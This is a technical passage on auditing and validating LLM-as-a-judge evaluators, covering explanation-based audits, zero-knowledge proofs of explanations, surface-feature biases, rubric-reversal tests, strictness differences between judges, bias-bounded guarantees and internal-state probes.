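For a linear classifier with counterfactual explanations, a single query is enough to find the relative weights of the features. The explanation is the closest input with the opposite verdict, and the shortest path across a flat boundary runs in the direction of the weights. If the closest alternative differs by 3 in accuracy, 0 in length and 4 in clarity, then length has a weight of zero. Neural evaluators have curved boundaries, so one counterfactual describes the boundary at only one point.

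In the worst case, a truthful provider can return Anchors rules whose regions give the auditor no more information than the verdict did. With typical regions, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries on an income dataset.

For decision trees, the explanation is the path from the root to the leaf. In the worst case the auditor has to explore the whole tree, but the averages over 1,000 audits of trees with a depth of 15 were far lower:

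| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries by random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Covertype (forests) | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit (loan defaults) | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

This could help with evaluators whose last step really is a tree, such as Gao and colleagues' SemTree. The method stops as soon as the feature appears on a path, taking this as proof that the tree uses it. But some splits, including two in SemTree's main tree, never change the decision, so the auditor would wrongly report a feature that appears only in such splits as influential.

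The assumption of truthfulness matters more. If the provider answers every query with a different model from the one it uses, *XAudit* acknowledges that no auditor can detect this from the answers. If the verdicts are real but the explanations may be false, the auditor has to verify the explanations, which can take more queries than they save. Checking an Anchors rule's precision to within 0.05 takes 738 texts by Hoeffding's inequality, while random testing would need 59 pairs to find a feature that changes 5% of verdicts. An auditor who expects false explanations should therefore skip them and test the feature directly. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem supports the same conclusion.

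### Access, weights and cryptographic proof

Better audits need either more access or a different kind of evidence.

| What the auditor gets | What it can certify | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on random texts | The rate of agreement on that source, within a margin | Other texts, and the reasons for agreement |
| Answers to queries of the auditor's choice | The effect of particular edits, and the existence of particular faults | Whether untested inputs have other faults |
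| The weights | The same for one exact version, plus findings about its internal workings | Whether an account of those workings is complete |
| A proof of correct computation | That the promised model and method produced the explanation | Whether the explanation is true |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should always have at least query access to a system. Queries reveal how that specific system behaves, and they work regardless of its internal design.

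*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that audits need more than queries. Queries can reveal a fault but can rarely rule one out. The paper points out that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black box without further assumptions. For example, Hoeffding's inequality assumes texts drawn at random from a fixed source, and Bilodeau and colleagues' detection formula assumes a limit on how fast the output can change.

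An auditor with access to a model's weights and internal states can gather some evidence that the model lacks a behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Without this access, an auditor can collect conversations and look for signs of it. An auditor with access can also train a classifier to tell from the model's internal states whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adapt. An auditor could use the same method to test whether an LLM judge's internal states encode an author's nationality.

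Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that an explanation of it is true. Integrated gradients requires the weights, and the impossibility theorem still covers it. A more dependable benefit of having the weights is that the auditor can run any number of tests on a version that nobody can swap halfway through. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data and documentation, which can help them decide what to test. For example, if a narrow group of people supplied the training data, the model may have absorbed that group's biases.

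To address providers' worries about leaks, Casper and colleagues propose visits to secure sites, confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors, and interfaces that run an auditor's analyses while the weights stay on the provider's servers.

Cryptography offers another way to keep the weights secret. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider can commit to LIME's settings in the same way. With every verdict, it sends a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof lets the recipient verify that the committed model and the agreed procedure produced the explanation, without learning anything else about the weights. The two sides jointly determine the random numbers that generate LIME's variants, so the provider can't keep drawing new ones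 until it gets a convenient set.

Creating a proof took up to about 1.5 minutes for networks with two layers of 16 units and at most 23 inputs. Verifying it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. Each proof covered 300 runs of a model with fewer than a thousand weights. An LLM judge has billions, so the same procedure would require vastly more computation.

The commitment makes any change to the model detectable, which sampling can't do. But the proof shows only that the LIME explanation was calculated correctly, and a correctly calculated explanation can still be uninformative. For instance, LIME's weights change with the kernel width, and an explanation at any width would come with a valid proof. The proof also doesn't cover how the provider trained the model. Yadav and colleagues note that this would take a separate proof of training, which other researchers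 have studied.

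## Checking whether the judgements themselves deserve trust

Suppose an auditor establishes that "Response A won because it is shorter" is a completely faithful explanation of a verdict. The auditor now understands the verdict but has no reason to trust it, because the shorter answer is often worse.

Such an evaluator can still get a respectable benchmark score. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated that always choosing the shorter response picks the labelled winner in 59.7% of the pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They say the benchmark's designers limited the length of winning responses to avoid favouring long answers, and that this favoured short ones instead.

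A faithful explanation helps here by exposing the bad reason, provided somebody recognises it as bad.

### What agreement with people can hide

The usual evidence that an evaluator's judgements are right is agreement with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues classify this as *convergent validity*, the correlation of a measurement with other measurements of the same thing. Such evidence is only as good as the human ratings. For SummEval, the dataset of rated news summaries, annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated the fluency of each from 1 to 5. Later studies tested LLM judges against these ratings using scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100. One gave the judge no definition of fluency, and another used its own definition. If the judge's scores correlate with the annotators' ratings, it is hard to say which quality both measure.

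Yang and colleagues found that fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that use an LLM judge explicitly validate it against human judgement (cited in Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*).

Chen and colleagues tested how much agreement is possible without assessing quality. They trained simple predictors to guess which of two responses a public dataset labelled as better, using surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting, short runs of characters and the number of hedging words. Random guessing would be right half the time.

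| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels predicted from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role of each response when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Role of each response when the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role of each response when the pair was built | 54.7% |

A fifth dataset, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single responses, so it has no figure for pairs. RM-Bench probably does best because it includes every response in three styles, which makes style a poor predictor of which response wins.

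A judge that matches 70% of MT-Bench's votes is therefore only slightly better than a predictor that can't assess the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting a dataset's *validation power*, which is the agreement people reach minus the agreement the best surface predictor reaches, both corrected for chance. If people matched 80% of MT-Bench's votes, their corrected agreement would be 0.60. The predictor's is 0.35, so the validation power would be 0.25, which is the margin a judge would have to show that it assesses more than surface features.

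Unlike most judges, the predictors had the advantage of learning from other labels in the same dataset. Chen and colleagues could test only two combinations of training a predictor on one dataset and applying it to another, and corrected agreement fell to 0.16 and 0.11. So a moderate level of agreement between judges and people can't rule out surface features as the cause, though the results don't show that they are the cause.

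Another surprise is that human votes were the easiest labels to predict. People may simply prefer longer answers, and a judge that matches their votes may share that preference. This is a fault if the score is supposed to measure something other than what people like, such as which answer is correct.

### Edits that should change the verdict

In measurement theory, a measure is *reliable* if repeated measurements are consistent, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly reliable but not valid. Most tests of LLM judges check whether an irrelevant edit changes the verdict, so a judge that always returned the same verdict would pass all of them.

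Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

S and R should both be close to 1. The stuck judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging the two rates would give both judges 0.5, so S and R have to be reported separately.

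The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The relevant edits either widened the claim's scope, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins", or made it stronger, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". The irrelevant edits changed formatting, word order or register. Earlier sections described similar rewrites as tests of explanations, which are checked against the evaluator's own response. Testing the judgements themselves requires someone to decide what the right response would be. Three annotators did this without knowing which sentence had been edited, and the researchers kept 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones.

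Seven judges gave graded scores, and the researchers chose a cut-off for each judge so that S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the relevant edits, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9%. All seven were better at detecting wider scope (38% on average) than greater strength (26%). They detected only 21% of hedge removals.

All seven judges are fairly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. Some also used only a few different grades, so a small change to a text may affect a judge's assessment without changing its grade. The high value of S doesn't cover padding, one of the best-known ways to influence a judge. The researchers dropped edits that add filler or extra detail because the annotators couldn't agree on whether such edits change what a sentence claims.

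### Turning the scale upside down

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested stability by editing the rubric instead of the text. A normal rubric might define 5 as "excellent" and 1 as "poor". The reversed version keeps every description but flips the numbers, so 1 is "excellent" and 5 is "poor". A summary that gets a 4 under the normal rubric should get a 2 under the reversed one, which converts back to 6 − 2 = 4.

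Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues ran the normal rubric twice. Their *deficit* is the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between a normal run and a reversed one. These are the results for five of the seven judges on SummEval:

| Judge | Normal and reversed agree | Two normal runs agree | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.779 | 0.806 | 0.03 |
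| GPT-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.652 | 0.901 | 0.25 |

Gemma 4 gives almost the same judgements when rerun under the normal rubric, so the reversal accounts for nearly all of its disagreement. The first column alone would be misleading, because there Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 look about equally robust. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, the deficit was positive in 34 of 35 combinations and above 0.02 in 30. In 25 of those 30, the confidence interval also excluded zero.

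Six of the seven judges had their smallest SummEval deficit on consistency, which a judge can check against the source article, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that numbers have more influence when a judge has to construct its own standard.

A deficit on this test shows that the scores depend partly on something other than the descriptions. It doesn't prove that the scores under the normal rubric are wrong, because a scale on which 1 is the best mark is unusual and people might make more mistakes with it too. Averaging the normal score and the converted one raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. It also improved the choice between two responses in 17 of 21 cases, although some of that gain may come from half-points breaking ties.

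### Twelve judges mark the same essays

Teachers who mark essays can agree on which are best and still differ in how strict they are. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for this difference in LLM judges, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting data. Twelve judges marked 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each three times. Eleven of the judges also marked 1,400 English essays, but the other became unavailable during the study.

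The exam has a scale of 0 to 1,000. These are the results for five judges:

| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart on the same essays, yet all twelve correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure strictness, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves it unchanged. Anyone choosing the judge with the highest correlation would have picked one that marked essays 147 points too low on average. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, but the 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend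 on them. In the English collections, the two trained human raters differed by no more than 1% of the scale on average, while the judges' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of it.

Strictness matters most when a score has an absolute meaning. With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge, Nova Lite, failed 56% of all essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Sunkavalli then corrected the judge's average using 100 essays with human scores. This reduced wrongful fails to 10%, but 16% of all essays now wrongly passed. A constant correction also can't fix a judge whose strictness varies with essay quality, as happened in two of the four English collections. Constant strictness cancels out when the same judge compares two texts. Correcting for strictness didn't change the ranking of the judges by more than chance would.

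Running a judge repeatedly doesn't correct its strictness either, because averaging more runs just gives a more precise estimate of a score that may be too low. By the usual standard of 0.80, nine of the twelve judges were consistent enough after one run and the other three after two.

Strictness changed between model versions in all five comparisons. The average score rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its results fall sharply even if the students wrote equally well. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted it would stay the same. A simple precaution is to have both versions mark the same set of essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes in strictness, but the smallest, 19 points,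 needed about 100.

### Reliable on average

Vaugrante and Hagendorff reach a more favourable conclusion, calling LLM judges "broadly trustworthy in aggregate". They had ten models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences and the toxicity of 521, varying the rating scale and the amount of detail in the prompt. They compared the ratings from the resulting 240 combinations with the average ratings of 10 to 15 people per sentence. After conversion to a scale of 1 to 7, a combination's average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points.

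Ratings of individual sentences were less accurate than the averages, because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out in an average. The typical error was 0.37 points per sentence for sentiment, and for toxicity it exceeded 0.5 in 83% of the combinations. Changing only the scale shifted the average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale of −3 to 3, perhaps because the judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of the midpoint between harmless and toxic.

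In a second task, the judges saw 600 answers to difficult exam questions, together with the correct answers, and decided whether each answer was right. The 60 judges, each a different combination of model, prompt and reasoning effort, were right 96.5% of the time on average. However, most of the labels used to score the judges came from their own verdicts. All 60 agreed on 429 answers and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124, and in both groups the majority verdict counted as correct. Only the remaining 47 answers were labelled by hand. As a result, a mistake shared by at least 90% of the judges counted as a correct verdict, and average accuracy would have been at least 90% even if the judges had got all 47 hand-labelled answers wrong.

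Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of mistake. With the shortest prompt, 81% of errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52% for the most detailed prompt. On the answers where nearly all combinations agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash's only errors were accepting wrong answers, while GPT-5.5's were rejecting correct ones. A developer who trains a model on these verdicts would therefore reward wrong answers if the judge were Gemini 3.7 Flash and discourage correct ones if it were GPT-5.5.

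The results are probably favourable largely because of the tasks. Comparing an answer with a known solution is easier than marking an essay, and averaging over hundreds of sentences hides mistakes about individual ones. These judges are therefore much more reliable for estimating how toxic a chatbot's responses are on average than for giving a student a single mark. Combining three different models reduced the average deviation by 35% to 37%, but combining models reduces only the errors they don't share.

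### A guarantee about measured bias

Tests like these measure a bias but don't limit it. The *bias-bounded evaluation* of Feuer and colleagues is meant to provide a formal limit. It requires that

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

Here D is a fixed batch of texts, D′ is the same batch after one of the responses receives a random edit of a chosen type, and M is the procedure that produces the published scores. The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists of scores. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, such an edit has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than half a point.

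To obtain this guarantee, the researchers measure the judge's sensitivity Δ, the root-mean-square change in its scores under the chosen edits. The proof requires

Δ · √(2/δ) < τ

For the values above, Δ must be below 0.035. If each edit either leaves a score unchanged or moves it by one point, only about one edit in 800 can move it. Few judges are that stable, so the method can first shrink all scores towards a central value, which reduces Δ by the same factor.

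This step can greatly compress the scores. Suppose that one edit in ten moves a score by one point, which makes Δ about 0.32. The scores then have to shrink to about a ninth of their original spread. On a five-point scale, the highest and lowest possible scores would be less than 0.45 apart, so no edit to a response could move its score by half a point, even if it completely reversed the judge's opinion. The method also adds random noise, but the theorem sets only an upper limit on the amount. The guarantee therefore comes from low measured sensitivity and the shrinking, not from the noise.

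Feuer and colleagues applied the method to four older judges on Arena-Hard-Auto. They considered schematic adherence (how well a judge's verdict matches its own criterion scores) and sensitivity to formatting. The adjusted results had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. Shrinking all scores by the same factor doesn't change their order, so a high correlation is expected and gives no evidence that the original ranking was right.

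The guarantee covers one batch of texts and the chosen type of edit. It extends to an unmeasured bias only if that bias is no larger than the measured one, which nobody can check without measuring it. A judge could be certified for formatting and still strongly favour its own writing. The estimate of Δ may be too low because it comes from a limited number of edits, and the basic procedure includes no margin for this. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. A judge that gives every essay 189 points too few could pass, because reformatting an essay doesn't change how strict the judge is. A judge that gives every text the same score would pass for any edit.

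### What the reported score leaves out

Every check so far uses only the judge's outputs. A wrong score can mean that the judge missed a fault, or that it detected the fault but didn't reflect it in the score, and the outputs alone often can't show which. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, looked for this information inside two open-weight judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters.

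The judges scored SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four criteria. The researchers recorded each judge's internal state just before it gave a score, at a layer near the output. They passed each state through a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites it as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each criterion, they kept the 42 to 87 features that were active more often for summaries that experts had rated highly, or more often for those rated poorly. They trained a *probe*, a simple regression model, to predict the expert rating from these features, using 1,280 summaries for training and the other 320 for testing.

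The table compares the agreement with experts of the judges' reported scores and of the probes. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement:

| Criterion | Gemma 3, score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
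| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better than the reported scores in seven of the eight comparisons, all except Gemma 3 on consistency. Both differences for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. For fluency, the reported scores systematically disagreed with the experts, while the probes agreed with them fairly well.

The rubric may have caused part of the problem with fluency. It asked for text without formatting problems, and all of SummEval's summaries are in lower case. A judge that deducted points for this would be stricter than the experts on every summary, which would lower alpha but not a correlation. The probes also had an advantage because only they learned from the experts' ratings. Haldar and colleagues checked this by fitting a similar model to the judges' reported output. Agreement improved but stayed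 below that of the probes on the internal features, so a difference in strictness doesn't explain the whole gap.

Checking only the outputs would have correctly shown that these fluency scores were bad. But it might also have led someone to conclude wrongly that the judges can't recognise fluent writing, and to replace the model when a better rubric or a different way of reading out the score might have been enough. For a person who receives only the score, it makes no practical difference whether the judge can recognise fluency if the score doesn't reflect it.

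The results cover two judges and one dataset of summaries from older systems. The same 16 systems wrote the summaries for training and testing, so a probe's predictions might depend partly on which system wrote a summary rather than on its quality, though simple text statistics predicted the ratings poorly. A probe also requires access to the judge's internal states and a set of expert ratings, and any faults in those ratings carry over to the probe. Above all, a probe shows only that the internal state contains information about quality, not that the judge uses it. To test that, researchers would have to change the features directly and see whether the score changes.
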